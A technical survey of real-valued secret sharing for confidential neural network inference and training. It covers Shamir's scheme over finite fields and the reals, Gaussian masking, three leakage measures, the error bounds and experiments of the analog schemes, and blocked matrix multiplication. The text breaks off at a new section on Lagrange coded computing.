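# Secret sharing over the real numbers for confidential neural network inference, and what privacy costs in accuracy

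## How inference is split across servers, and why real numbers cannot be hidden perfectly

Secret sharing is a family of cryptographic methods that split data into shares, so that a large enough set of shares determines the data while a smaller set reveals nothing or almost nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known scheme in 1979. Some arithmetic on the data can be done using only the shares, so secret sharing can be used for computation as well as storage. Rented machines that each hold one share can do most of the computation for inference (running a trained neural network on a new input) without any of them being able to read the input.

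In the simplest case, a client holds a number x and uses two servers to compute a·x, where a is a public constant. The client draws a random number n, sends n to one server and x + n to the other, receives a·n and a·(x + n) in return, and subtracts to get a·x. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) starts from this example. If x and n are integers modulo a fixed number and n is uniformly random, then x + n is also uniformly random, and neither server learns anything about x. If they are real numbers, x + n always reveals some information about x. Real-valued secret sharing, or analog secret sharing, allows this leak because ordinary processors do floating-point arithmetic faster than modular arithmetic. Making n larger reduces the leak but also reduces numerical accuracy.

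### The client, the servers and the layer

The client encodes its input as N shares, sends one to each of N servers and combines their answers. The servers are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn the input from everything they receive. Up to t of them may collude by pooling their shares, and the privacy guarantee has to hold against every group of that size. Some servers, called stragglers, may answer too late or not at all. The recovery threshold is the number of answers the client needs, and having more servers than this lets it tolerate some stragglers. Encoding data across servers so that a subset of the answers is enough is called coded computing.

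This threat model has gaps that matter in practice. It assumes that servers are honest but curious, meaning they never deliberately return a wrong answer, so the basic schemes offer no defence against sabotage. The number t includes all servers that pool their information, whoever runs them, and a client that rents all N servers from one company gives that company all N shares. In the setting of Soleymani and colleagues, the servers work in parallel without communicating. Protocols for secure multiparty computation, an older line of work, let the parties exchange messages during the calculation, which slows it down.

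A typical layer of a neural network computes φ(Wx + b), where x is the vector of numbers entering the layer, W is a matrix of weights learned in training, b is a vector of constants, and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix product. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, computing Wx takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while φ takes only 4,096 evaluations. The servers can therefore do the multiplication, while the client reconstructs the product, applies φ, and makes fresh shares for the next layer. This requires one round trip between the client and the servers per layer.

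The difficulty of the servers' task depends on whether they may see W. With open weights, the servers hold W in the clear, perhaps because the model is public, and only x is secret. Each output is then a linear function of the secret, meaning a sum of secret numbers times known constants. With private weights, W is secret too, so the servers receive shares of both W and x and have to multiply one by the other. Makkonen and Hollanti (2022), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers*, study the general problem, in which a user wants the product of two secret matrices and some of the servers collude while others are slow.

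### Shamir's scheme over a finite field

Shamir's scheme works in a finite field, such as the integers from 0 to p − 1 with addition and multiplication modulo a prime p. To share a secret s against t colluding servers, the client draws t uniformly random field elements r₁, …, r_t and forms the polynomial

P(z) = s + r₁z + r₂z² + … + r_t z^t.

Server i receives the value P(zᵢ), where the points zᵢ are public, distinct and non-zero.

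Suppose p = 31, t = 1 and the three servers are at the points 1, 2 and 3. The secret input is 5, the client draws the random coefficient 12, and the shares are the values of 5 + 12z at those points. The weight is 3, and if it is private, the client shares it too, say with 3 + 7z.

| Server | Share of the input | Share times the open weight 3 | Share of the private weight | Product of the two shares |
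|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 29 | 25 | 17 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 24 | 23 |

All entries are modulo 31. Server 1 sees 17. If the secret were 0, the random coefficient would have to be 17; if the secret were 1, it would have to be 16. Each of the 31 candidate secrets fits exactly one coefficient in this way. Because the client drew the coefficient uniformly, 17 is equally likely under every candidate, so server 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share. The same argument works for larger t, with t shares and t coefficients, because the linear equations that connect them have exactly one solution for each candidate secret.

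With the open weight, the three answers 20, 25 and 30 lie on the line 15 + 5z, and any two of them determine that line. From servers 1 and 2 the client computes 2·20 − 25 = 15, which is 3·5, so it need not wait for server 3 if that server is slow. In general, computing a linear function of the secret leaves the degree of the polynomial at t, and t + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree t. Fewer answers cannot be enough, because if t answers determined the result, t colluding servers could compute it themselves and, if the weight is known and non-zero, recover the secret.

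When the weight is private, each server multiplies two shares, and the answers lie on the product of two lines, (5 + 12z)(3 + 7z), which modulo 31 is 15 + 9z + 22z². Fitting a line through the first two answers would wrongly give the client 2·15 − 28 = 2. The client needs all three answers, which give 3·15 − 3·28 + 23 = −16, or 15 modulo 31. Multiplication doubles the degree from t to 2t, so the recovery threshold rises to 2t + 1. Cadambe, Devulapalli and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication*, describe this as the honest-majority requirement of the classical protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson. Under this requirement, the servers that do not collude must outnumber those that do if the client wants the exact product and perfect privacy.

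Soleymani and colleagues give the threshold as Dt + 1 for a polynomial function of degree D. This is why the client usually stays involved between layers. If φ were squaring and the servers ran ten layers with open weights on their own, the degree would double at each layer and reach 1,024, so the client would need 1,025 servers even for t = 1. Functions such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero are not polynomials, so the servers could only approximate them.

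### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

A network's weights and inputs are fractions, but Shamir's scheme needs field elements. The standard solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each value by a power of two, rounds it to an integer and reduces it modulo p. The modulus p must be large enough to hold the results of the computation. With 12 binary places and values smaller than 8 in size, every scaled number is below 2¹⁵ and every product of two is below 2³⁰. A sum of 4,096 such products can approach 2⁴², and since it may have either sign, p must exceed 2⁴³. If p is too small, the sum wraps around and the client decodes a number unrelated to the true one. Makkonen and Hollanti (2025), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication*, call such errors catastrophic. Systems that share integers can prevent them by choosing a large enough p, and these systems are the exact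 alternative to real-valued schemes.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that scales them. The 64-bit format has 52 bits for the digits and 11 for the exponent. Its range is so wide that overflow is rarely a concern, but every operation rounds its result, with an error proportional to the size of the result. In the 32-bit format, one rounding introduces a relative error of at most about 6·10⁻⁸.

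Floating-point rounding error grows in proportion to the size of the number, so it becomes harmful when a client adds a large mask to a small input. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart. If a client hides an input between −1 and 1 by adding noise of about one million, the share keeps about four binary places of the input, and subtracting the noise later does not recover the rest. Using more digits or less noise would preserve more of the input.

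### Why no noise on the real line is perfect

No noise distribution over the real numbers can hide a secret completely, however large the noise. Makkonen and Hollanti give the usual reason, which is that a perfect mask over a finite field is uniform and no uniform distribution exists over all the real numbers. Ruling out non-uniform noise as well takes a further short argument.

Let the share be x + N, where N is noise that the client draws independently of the secret x, and suppose that the share is statistically independent of x. Take two different possible secrets x₀ and x₁, and let d = x₁ − x₀. Independence means that x₀ + N and x₁ + N have the same distribution, and therefore so do N and N + d. Now use the characteristic function of N, which is c(u) = E[exp(iuN)]: the average position of a point on the unit circle at angle uN. Shifting N by d multiplies c(u) by exp(iud). Equal distributions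 have equal characteristic functions, so

c(u) = exp(iud) · c(u) for every real number u.

This equation forces c(u) to be zero wherever exp(iud) differs from 1, which includes every u strictly between 0 and 2π/|d|. So c is zero at points arbitrarily close to zero. But c(0) = 1, and c is continuous because the angle uN is close to zero with high probability when u is small enough. So c must also be near 1 close to zero, which is a contradiction, and no such N exists. The proof assumes nothing about the variance of the noise, or even that the noise has a density.

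Another proof is to divide the real line into consecutive intervals of length |d|. If N and N + d have the same distribution, each interval has the same probability as the next, so all of them have equal probability. Because there are infinitely many intervals, their total probability is either zero or infinite, which contradicts the requirement that it equal one.

In Shamir's scheme over the reals each share is again the secret plus a random quantity, so even one server acting alone learns something.

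### Wrapping around, and what it breaks

Both proofs assume an infinite line. They fail on a circle, where real numbers can be hidden perfectly. *Infinite Secret Sharing* (Dibert and Csirmaz, 2013) describes a scheme by Chor and Kushilevitz in which every number lies between 0 and 1 and addition keeps only the fractional part. The dealer draws uniformly random shares and takes the fractional part of their sum as the secret. All the shares together determine the secret, but any collection with one share missing is independent of the secret. To share a number chosen in advance, the dealer draws all shares but one at random and solves for the last.

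When N and N + 1 are the same point, the characteristic function c is defined only at the frequencies u = 2πk for whole numbers k, because exp(iuN) has a single value only there. Uniform noise has c = 1 at k = 0 and c = 0 at every other k, which satisfies the equation above for every shift d. Continuity does not rule out this drop from 1 to 0, because there are no frequencies between k = 0 and k = 1.

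But inference also needs multiplication, and there wrapping fails. Let x = 0.7 and n = 0.6. The sum 1.3 wraps to 0.3, so one server holds 0.3 and the other holds 0.6. With a weight of 3, the servers return 0.9 and 1.8. The difference is −0.9, which wraps to 0.1, the fractional part of the true answer, 2.1. With a weight of 0.5, the servers return 0.15 and 0.3. The difference is −0.15, which wraps to 0.85, but the true answer is 0.35.

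The error of one half comes from the whole turn that wrapping removed. The masked share is x + n − k, where k is 0 or 1, so multiplying by w leaves over a term w·k. If w is an integer, so is w·k, and wrapping removes it, but for other weights it stays. The client made the shares, so it knows k for every input and could subtract the leftover terms. But for a whole layer these terms form the vector Wk, and to compute it the client would have to add up columns of W, the matrix whose product it wanted to outsource. Multiplying two secret reals on a circle also fails, because x and x + 1 are the same point on the circle, yet replacing x by x + 1 changes the product xy by y. The two options are therefore fixed-point sharing, which turns the weights into integers and keeps perfect privacy, and real-valued sharing, which keeps the weights as they are but leaks some information.

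### Three measures of the leak

A client that accepts some leakage needs to quantify it. Researchers use three measures, which can differ by orders of magnitude for the same scheme.

Mutual-information leakage bounds, in bits, what the colluding servers' shares reveal about the secret. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (Kuskonmaz, Gundersen and Wisniewski, 2022) defines mutual information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution of secret and share and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities. The guarantee is the largest value over all groups of t servers and all distributions of the secret within a bounded range. The range must be bounded because otherwise a secret could be much larger than any noise.

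When a secret comes from a finite list, the servers can determine it if their shares carry as many bits of information about it as it contains. Kuskonmaz and colleagues warn that mutual information cannot be interpreted this way for real numbers, which take infinitely many bits to write down. For example, if a faulty scheme reveals the whole secret once in a million uses and otherwise reveals nothing, the mutual information between the secret and the shares is one millionth of a bit for a fair coin flip but infinite for a continuous real number.

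The distinguishing advantage, which is easier to interpret, is the largest total-variation distance between the distributions of the shares under two possible secrets. The total-variation distance is the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the colluding servers know that the secret is one of two equally likely values, they can guess it correctly with probability at most ½ + η/2, where η is the advantage. The coin-flip scheme with the rare fault has an advantage of one in a million.

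Cadambe and colleagues define a scheme as having differential privacy parameter ε if, for any two secrets at most one unit apart and any set of values that t colluding servers might observe, the probabilities of that set under the two secrets differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Differential privacy began as a guarantee for people in a database, and its definition compared two databases that differ in one person's record. Here the secret number takes the place of the database. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, interprets the definition as a limit on how well an attacker who knows both distributions can tell them apart with a hypothesis test. With ε = 0.1, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time under one secret detects the other at most about 5.5% of the time.

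The strictest of the measures is ε, because it covers every possible observation, including very rare ones, and the rare-fault scheme has no finite ε. The unit also matters. If the data range from −r to r, a guarantee of ε for secrets one unit apart weakens to about 2rε for secrets at opposite ends of the range.

### One number under Gaussian noise

Real-valued sharing usually uses Gaussian noise, and for a single masked number all three measures take only short calculations. Let |x| ≤ r, and let the share be x + N, where N is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. We call σ/r the noise ratio.

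Makkonen and Hollanti derive the mutual information from entropies. It equals the entropy of the share minus the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with a given variance the normal one has the greatest entropy, ½·log₂(2πe·variance), and the variance of the share is at most r² + σ². Subtracting gives

leakage ≤ ½·log₂(1 + r²/σ²) bits,

or about 0.72 divided by the square of the noise ratio once the noise is large. For complex-valued noise of the same total variance the bound of Soleymani and colleagues is twice as high, since half of that noise lies along the imaginary axis, where it does nothing to mask a real secret. Either way the leakage falls towards zero as σ grows and never reaches it. *Secure Multi-User Linearly-Separable Distributed Computing* (2026) has a proof of the same pattern for a system with many users: for every positive leakage level, some variance of the Gaussian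 randomness achieves it.

The two secrets that are easiest to tell apart are −r and r. The bell curves of their shares cross at zero, so the best guess follows the sign of the share, and the distinguishing advantage is exactly 2Φ(r/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For large noise, this is about 0.80 divided by the noise ratio σ/r.

| Noise ratio | Mutual-information leakage, at most (bits) | Distinguishing advantage | Chance of guessing between −r and r |
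|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 0.080 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.000072 | 0.0080 | 50.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.00000072 | 0.00080 | 50.04% |

Ten times more noise divides the leakage in bits by a hundred but the attacker's advantage only by ten. A leakage of a millionth of a bit is therefore less safe than it sounds, because with Gaussian noise it corresponds to an advantage of nearly one in a thousand. A general inequality from Soleymani and colleagues has the same square-root form and limits the advantage to at most √(2 × leakage).

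These figures are also for one number, and an input has many. Makkonen and Hollanti bound the average leakage per input symbol, so the bound on total leakage is that figure times the number of symbols. The attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of symbols. For 4,096 numbers under independent noise at a ratio of 1,000, an attacker choosing between two inputs that differ by the full range in every position has an advantage of 0.051, about 64 times the figure in the table.

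For ε the calculation ends differently. Compare secrets x and x + 1, given an observed share y. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is

(1 − 2(y − x)) / (2σ²),

a straight line in y. A share far enough out in the tail makes it as large as one likes, so no finite ε bounds it, whatever the variance. *Differential Private Discrete Noise Adding Mechanism* (2022) contains a formal proof. The failure is specific to tails that thin out as fast as the Gaussian's. Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|y|/b), keeps the logarithm within 1/b everywhere, which is a finite ε. Wrapping would also repair it: as *Infinite Probabilistic Secret Sharing* (2013) notes, the fractional part of a normal variable has a density between 1/c and c for some constant c, so no ratio exceeds c².

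Users of Gaussian noise therefore quote a pair (ε, δ), where δ allows for the rare shares that break the bound. In the version that *Obtaining (ε,δ)-differential privacy guarantees when using a Poisson mechanism* (2024) works out for secrets one unit apart, δ is the probability that the logarithm falls outside the range from −ε to ε:

δ = 1 − Φ(σε − 1/(2σ)) + Φ(−σε − 1/(2σ)).

With σ = 10, this gives δ = 0.32 for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.0027 for ε = 0.3 and δ = 6·10⁻⁷ for ε = 0.5. All three pairs describe the same noise. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, object to publishing only one such pair for a machine-learning system, because a single pair is also compatible with mechanisms that permit highly accurate attacks. For Gaussian masking, a report can avoid this problem by stating σ and the range of the data, from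 which a reader can calculate every pair.

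## Shamir's scheme with Gaussian noise

The most direct way to move Shamir's scheme to the real numbers is to keep the polynomial and change the randomness. Soleymani and colleagues did this in their 2020 preprint, and in 2022 they published a revised version, *Analog Secret Sharing with Applications to Private Distributed Learning*. To share a secret s of size at most r against t colluding servers, the client draws t random coefficients and forms

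p(z) = s + n₁z + n₂z² + … + n_t z^t.

Each coefficient is a complex number with independent normal real and imaginary parts, mean zero and total variance σ²/t. Server i receives p(ωᵢ), where the points ωᵢ are the N-th roots of unity. These are the complex numbers whose N-th power is 1, and they are evenly spaced around the unit circle. Because every ωᵢ has absolute value 1, the noise in every share has variance σ².

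Each server applies a public polynomial f of degree D to its share. The answers are values of f(p(z)), which has degree Dt and constant term f(s), so N = Dt + 1 servers are enough. The client recovers f(s) by averaging the answers. The k-th powers of the N-th roots of unity add up to zero unless k is a multiple of N, so the terms from z to z^(Dt) cancel in the average. The scheme makes no provision for stragglers, so the client has to wait for every server.

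Real evaluation points work less well than roots of unity in floating-point arithmetic, though they would work equally well in exact arithmetic. Recovering a polynomial from its values can magnify rounding errors in those values, and the largest possible magnification is called the condition number. Makkonen and Hollanti point out that it grows exponentially with the number of real points, but is 1, the lowest possible value, for a full set of roots of unity.

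### One neuron on four servers

In this example, a neuron has two secret inputs, 1 and 3, open weights 2 and −1, and the constant 3. Its value before the nonlinear function is 2·1 − 3 + 3 = 2. With t = 1, each input needs one noise coefficient, and the client draws 4 + 3i for the first input and 8 − 4i for the second. The four servers correspond to the points 1, i, −1 and −i.

| Server's point | Share of first input | Share of second input | Neuron's value on the shares | Its cube |
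|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3i | 11 − 4i | 2 + 10i | −592 − 880i |
| i | −2 + 4i | 7 + 8i | −8 | −512 |
| −1 | −3 − 3i | −5 + 4i | 2 − 10i | −592 + 880i |
| −i | 4 − 4i | −1 − 8i | 12 | 1,728 |

If the servers return the fourth column, the client averages the four values, gets 2, and applies the nonlinear function itself. Two servers would have been enough, because the function the servers compute is linear and the answers at 1 and −1 average to 2.

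In the last column, the servers also apply the nonlinearity, here a cube. This raises the degree to 3, so all four servers are needed. Their answers add up to 32, so the average is 8, which is 2³.

The correct answer is 8, but one server returned 1,728 because it cubed the noise along with the data. With combined noise of a million instead of ten, the servers' results would be around 10¹⁸. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart at that size, so the 8 would be lost to rounding.

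### The error bound

Soleymani and colleagues turn this effect into a theorem. Let m be the largest size a noise coefficient can take, v the number of precision bits (52 in the 64-bit format) and c the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of f. If mt + r is at least 1, the published version gives

error in f(s) ≤ c · (mt + r)^D · 2^(−v).

The preprint has 2^(−(v+1)) as the last factor, which is the error of rounding to the nearest number.

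The proof starts with a share, which is the secret plus t coefficients, each multiplied by a number of size 1, so its size is at most mt + r. Applying f to the share gives an answer of size at most c(mt + r)^D. Rounding that answer for storage changes it by a fraction of at most 2^(−v), and the client's averaging does not magnify the change. The theorem covers only the rounding of these final answers. In a real layer, a server that adds thousands of products also rounds every partial sum, so the error can be larger.

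A normal variable has no largest value, so the client has to truncate the noise by discarding draws larger than m. This makes the shares slightly easier to tell apart, but the effect shrinks like exp(−α²/2), where α is the cut-off in standard deviations. For α = 10, this factor is about 10⁻²².

### Leakage as the capacity of a channel

For the leakage, Soleymani and colleagues borrow a result from communication engineering. A server that receives s plus Gaussian noise is in the position of a radio receiver, with the secret as the transmitted signal. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all input distributions with a given average power. An engineer wants the capacity to be high, and here the client wants it low. Since the secret never exceeds r, its average power is at most r², and Shannon's formula for the Gaussian channel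 gives

leakage to one server ≤ log₂(1 + r²/σ²) bits.

Because the capacity is a maximum over input distributions, the bound holds whatever the client's data look like.

The proof bounds the distinguishing advantage using the Hellinger distance, which has a simple closed form and gives an upper bound on the total-variation distance. The advantage is at most √(2(1 − exp(−r²/σ²))), or about 1.41·r/σ when the noise is large. The exact value for the secrets −r and r is about 1.13·r/σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

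Together, the two bounds show how much privacy a given number format allows. If the noise is ρ times as large as the data, the servers' answers are about ρ^D times as large as the result the client wants, and the noise uses up D·log₁₀ρ decimal digits of the between 15 and 16 that the 64-bit format has. Soleymani and colleagues remark that once the noise takes more digits than the format has, none of the secret can be recovered, so no better proof could improve the exponent D.

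| What the servers compute | Degree | Noise-to-data ratio that leaves no digits | Ratio that leaves three digits | One server's advantage with three digits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with open weights | 1 | 4.5·10¹⁵ | 4.5·10¹² | 3·10⁻¹³ |
| Layer with private weights | 2 | 6.7·10⁷ | 2.1·10⁶ | 7·10⁻⁷ |
| Product of three secrets | 3 | 1.7·10⁵ | 1.7·10⁴ | 9·10⁻⁵ |

These figures describe the leakage of a single number and leave out the safety margin for truncation and the rounding inside long sums, but comparing the rows is still useful. With open weights and 64-bit arithmetic, the leak can be small enough that few people would object to it. Each additional secret factor in the product increases the leak by several orders of magnitude.

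### What colluding servers learn

Servers that pool their shares can cancel part of the noise. The case D = 1 shows how. There are then N = t + 1 servers, and all N shares average to s. If t of them collude, only one share is missing, and the average of the t shares they hold is s minus the missing server's noise divided by t. Their noise is therefore t times smaller than that of a single server. Soleymani and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the capacity of a channel that has one transmitting and t receiving antennas:

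leakage to t servers ≤ log₂(1 + t²r²/σ²) bits.

The corresponding bound on the advantage is about 1.70·t·r/σ.

Both versions state this bound for every degree D, but the proof only covers D = 1. It assumes that the noise in any two shares has correlation −1/t, which is true when N = t + 1. A function of higher degree needs Dt + 1 servers, which are closer together on the circle. Neighbours therefore receive similar noise, which they can cancel more effectively. For t = 2 and D = 2 there are five servers, and two neighbours obtain log₂(1 + 7.2·r²/σ²) bits instead of the stated log₂(1 + 4·r²/σ²).

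The exact factor can be computed by expanding the product of (1 − z/ω) over the colluders' points ω, adding up the squared sizes of all the coefficients except the constant one, and multiplying by t. When the servers crowd together on the circle, the product for neighbouring points approaches (1 − z)^t, whose coefficients are the binomial numbers. The factor then approaches 10 for t = 2, 57 for t = 3 and 1.8 million for t = 10, where the published bound gives 4, 9 and 100. For t = 10, a client could therefore need up to 136 times more noise than the bound implies, and adding it would lose another four decimal digits with D = 2. The bound is correct for t = 1, the case in all the experiments.

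### The training experiments

The experiments train models, mostly classifiers of handwritten digits. In the preprint, Soleymani and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, with four servers and t = 1, to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels, using learned weights, and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped function called the sigmoid.

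The number four comes from the degree of a training step. Let X be the matrix of images and h the current weights. The client replaces the sigmoid with the line ½ + x/4, so each step requires the product XᵀXh. X and h are both secret, and X appears twice, so the degree is 3. The client shares X once, at the start. In each iteration, it shares h with fresh noise, averages the servers' answers and updates h. The accuracy closely followed that of ordinary training on one machine.

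The preprint reports this result together with an advantage below 10⁻¹⁵ for the data and 2·10⁻¹⁴ for the model. With pixel values up to 255, an advantage that small requires noise of about 10¹⁸, the figure the preprint gives. But at 10¹⁸ the spacing of 64-bit floating-point numbers is 128, so a pixel between 0 and 255 rounds to 0, 128 or 256 as soon as the client adds the noise. The servers then multiply three such numbers, giving answers around 10⁵⁴ with rounding errors around 10³⁸. No training could succeed on those answers, so the accuracy and the leakage cannot describe the same run. The preprint's trade-off table contains a related error, since its third column is labeled 10¹⁸ but the values in it fit noise of 10¹⁵.

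The published version fixes most of this. Soleymani and colleagues reran the main experiments with noise between 10⁵ and 10⁷. The first experiment uses GISETTE, which has 6,000 training images of the digits 4 and 9 with 5,000 features each, scaled so that no value exceeds 1. With σ = 5·10⁵, the accuracy is again close to that of ordinary training, and the stated advantage is at most 10⁻⁵ for the data and 2.5·10⁻⁴ for the model. The bound for the data is ten orders of magnitude weaker than the preprint's, but the introduction still repeats the old claim of 10⁻¹⁵ on MNIST. The third column of the table is now labeled 10¹⁴, which fits its values (an error of up to 0.35 and an advantage of 4·10⁻¹² for a linear function of a pixel). In the second column, the error corresponds to noise of 10¹⁰ but the leakage corresponds to noise of 10¹¹.

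An advantage of 10⁻⁵ applies to one feature of one image. Under the same bound, if two images differ as much as possible in all 5,000 features, a server's advantage in telling them apart can reach 2·10⁻⁴. For two training sets that differ everywhere, it can reach about 1.5%. The leakage about the model also grows with the number of iterations, because the servers receive new shares of h each time. The stated figure allows for 20 iterations. The leakage about the images does not grow, since the client shares them only once.

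Training worked at σ = 5·10⁵, even though this noise exceeds the ratio of 1.7·10⁵ at which a product of three numbers keeps no correct digits. This is probably because XᵀXh adds up a very large number of such products. The true terms mostly reinforce one another while the noise terms partly cancel, so the sum keeps digits that the single products lose. Gradient descent also tolerates small random errors, because it adjusts the weights step by step and later steps can correct earlier ones.

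Inference in a deep network can't correct errors in this way, because an error in one layer goes straight into the next. None of the experiments tests this. The published version covers logistic regression, linear regression on data from a power plant, and a classifier for all ten MNIST digits with a single layer of weights.

Soleymani and colleagues also compare their scheme with *CodedPrivateML* (2019), which trains the same kind of model but converts the data to integers and shares them over a finite field. Avestimehr co-wrote both papers. On the digits 3 and 7, with 64-bit numbers and 15 iterations, the finite-field scheme's accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing, once the training set exceeds 100 images. The cause is overflow, which their floating-point scheme avoids.

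By contrast, *CodedPrivateML* itself reports an accuracy of 95.04% after 25 iterations, against 95.98% for conventional logistic regression. One difference is that the comparison encodes all the data as a single block, whereas the finite-field scheme can split it into several, which shortens the sums each server computes. Coarser scaling or a larger modulus would also prevent the overflow. The collapse is therefore evidence that fixed-point parameters need care as the data set grows, but only weak evidence against fixed-point sharing itself.

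The speed comparison is more reliable. On a dual-core laptop, training with 1,000 images took 0.25 seconds with floating-point shares and 0.72 seconds with the finite field. With 5,000 images, it took 1.38 and 5.94 seconds, respectively. These times exclude overflow checks, which would slow the finite-field scheme further.

### Shares on the real line

Tjell and Wisniewski (2021), in *Privacy in Distributed Computations based on Real Number Secret Sharing*, proposed a scheme that uses no complex numbers. If the client simply evaluates s + cz at real points, with c normally distributed, the server at point α receives s + cα, so its share contains less noise the closer α is to zero. With servers at 1, 2 and 3 and a large amount of noise, the first server's share leaks nine times as many bits as the third's. Dibert and Csirmaz had found the same dependence in 2013, in a version where the dealer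 draws the whole polynomial at random and uses its value at zero as the secret. When too few participants pool their shares, the remaining uncertainty about the secret depends on which participants they are, not on the values of their shares.

*Secure PAC Bayesian Regression via Real Shamir Secret Sharing* (Gundersen, Kuskonmaz and Wisniewski, 2021) explains the remedy that Tjell and Wisniewski chose. The client picks t of the servers at random, gives them pure Gaussian noise as their shares, and computes the other shares from the polynomial that passes through those values and through the secret at zero. This makes the size of the noise easier to control, but how well the secret is hidden still depends on the servers' evaluation points. With t = 1 and the points 1, 2 and 3 again, if the client gives the third server the noise β, the first server receives ⅔s + ⅓β, in which the secret has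 twice the weight of the noise. If the client picks the first server instead, that server receives only noise. The client therefore has to choose the noise variance for the worst possible selection of servers. On the unit circle, with t = 1, every server receives the same amount of noise, so this problem does not arise.

Real-valued shares also appeal to Gundersen and colleagues because they make division easier. Division in a finite field does not correspond to division of ordinary numbers, and the group cites protocols that need 17 rounds of communication for a single quotient of 32-bit numbers. With real shares, the servers can multiply a secret x by a shared random mask of the form ±e^R, where R is normal, and reveal the product to each other. They then multiply their shares of the mask by the product's reciprocal, which gives them shares of 1/x. The method leaks at most ½·log₂(1 + Var(log|x|)/Var(R))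 bits. It replaces Tjell and Wisniewski's inversion method, whose privacy analysis had a small flaw.

The analysis covers one operation at a time. For a complete regression, which chains many operations, Gundersen and colleagues tested statistically whether the messages are independent of the data, given what the servers are allowed to know. They argue that if the test does not reject independence, the leakage must be close to zero. This is much weaker than a bound, because a test can also miss a dependence when the sample is too small or when the dependence takes a form the test is not designed to detect.

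### Multiplying two hidden matrices

When the weights are private, the servers have to multiply two secret matrices. If the client simply shares both, the scheme needs three servers for t = 1, and each does as much work as computing the product in the clear.

Makkonen and Hollanti reduce the work per server by cutting the matrices into blocks. The client splits A into M vertical strips and B into M horizontal ones, so that AB = A₁B₁ + … + A_M B_M, and encodes them as

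f(z) = A₁ + A₂z + … + A_M z^(M−1) + R₁z^M + … + R_t z^(M+t−1),

g(z) = B₁ + B₂z^(−1) + … + B_M z^(−(M−1)) + S₁z + … + S_t z^t,

where the R and S are matrices of complex Gaussian noise. This is the form they use in their 2025 paper. The negative powers line up the blocks. The product of strip j of A and strip k of B carries the power z^(j−k), so the constant term collects exactly the pairs with j = k, which add up to AB. Every term with noise in it has a positive power. If the client uses M + 2t servers at the roots of unity and averages their answers, only AB is left. With M = 8 and t = 1, ten servers each do an eighth of the multiplication, and the total work is 1.25 times that of the plain product instead of three times.

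In this form, the client needs an answer from every server. To tolerate stragglers, it can solve for the polynomial instead of averaging, which requires 2M + 2t − 1 answers from a larger group of servers. The points of the servers that answer are then no longer evenly spaced on the circle, so the condition number rises above 1. It grows only polynomially with the number of servers if the number of stragglers stays fixed.

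When the data are real, complex shares waste half of each number, and the servers still have to do complex arithmetic. The 2025 paper avoids this by packing two halves of a real matrix into one complex matrix. If A has the halves A₁ and A₂, and B has the halves B₁ and B₂, the packed matrices are A₁ + iA₂ and B₁ − iB₂. The real part of their product is A₁B₁ + A₂B₂, which is AB. For example, if the halves of A are 2 and 1 and those of B are 3 and 5, the product (2 + i)(3 − 5i) is 11 − 7i, and its real part is 2·3 + 1·5 = 11. The servers compute and return only the real part, which takes as much computation as an ordinary real multiplication. The averaging version still needs M + 2t servers, while the version for stragglers needs 2M + 4t − 1 answers.

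For inference, the client must process every entry of a weight matrix to make a share of it, which takes about as much arithmetic as multiplying the matrix by one input vector. Outsourcing therefore saves the client work only if it shares the weights once and reuses the shares for many inputs. The leakage about the weights then stays fixed, as it did for the training images.

Both factors now contain noise, so the entries the servers compute are about σ² in size, and the rounding error grows in proportion to σ². Makkonen and Hollanti confirmed this in 2022 by multiplying random 36×36 matrices a thousand times in 64-bit arithmetic. If σ increases tenfold, the client therefore loses two decimal digits of accuracy, compared with one when the weights are open.

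In the 2025 tests, which used 256×256 matrices in 32-bit arithmetic, the error rose exponentially with t. Makkonen and Hollanti conclude that their schemes do not suit large groups of colluding servers. Part of the growth in error is unavoidable, because with many servers on the circle the leakage to t neighbours approaches a value that rises almost fourfold with each additional colluder. Another part comes from their formula for the noise variance, which grows as N^(2t−2) and is larger than a given leakage δ requires. For a single block, t = 2 and five servers, the formula gives a variance of 50/δ for data of size at most 1, while a direct calculation for the worst pair of servers gives 3.6/δ. A client that follows the formula therefore accepts about 14 times more rounding error than necessary. The 2022 paper computes the variance directly from the colluders' positions. This requires taking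 a maximum over all possible groups, although Makkonen and Hollanti conjecture that neighbouring servers are always the worst case. The client must also know the covariance of its data.

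## Analog Lagrange coded computing: batches of inputs and slow servers

Shamir's scheme uses a separate polynomial for every block of data. If a client has five inputs, each server runs the model on five shares, which is as much work as running it on the five inputs themselves. Lagrange coded computing packs several blocks into one polynomial, so each server works on a single share the size of one block. Yu, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for finite fields in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, and Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr (2020) adapted it to floating-point numbers in *Analog Lagrange Coded Computing*.

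### One polynomial for several blocks

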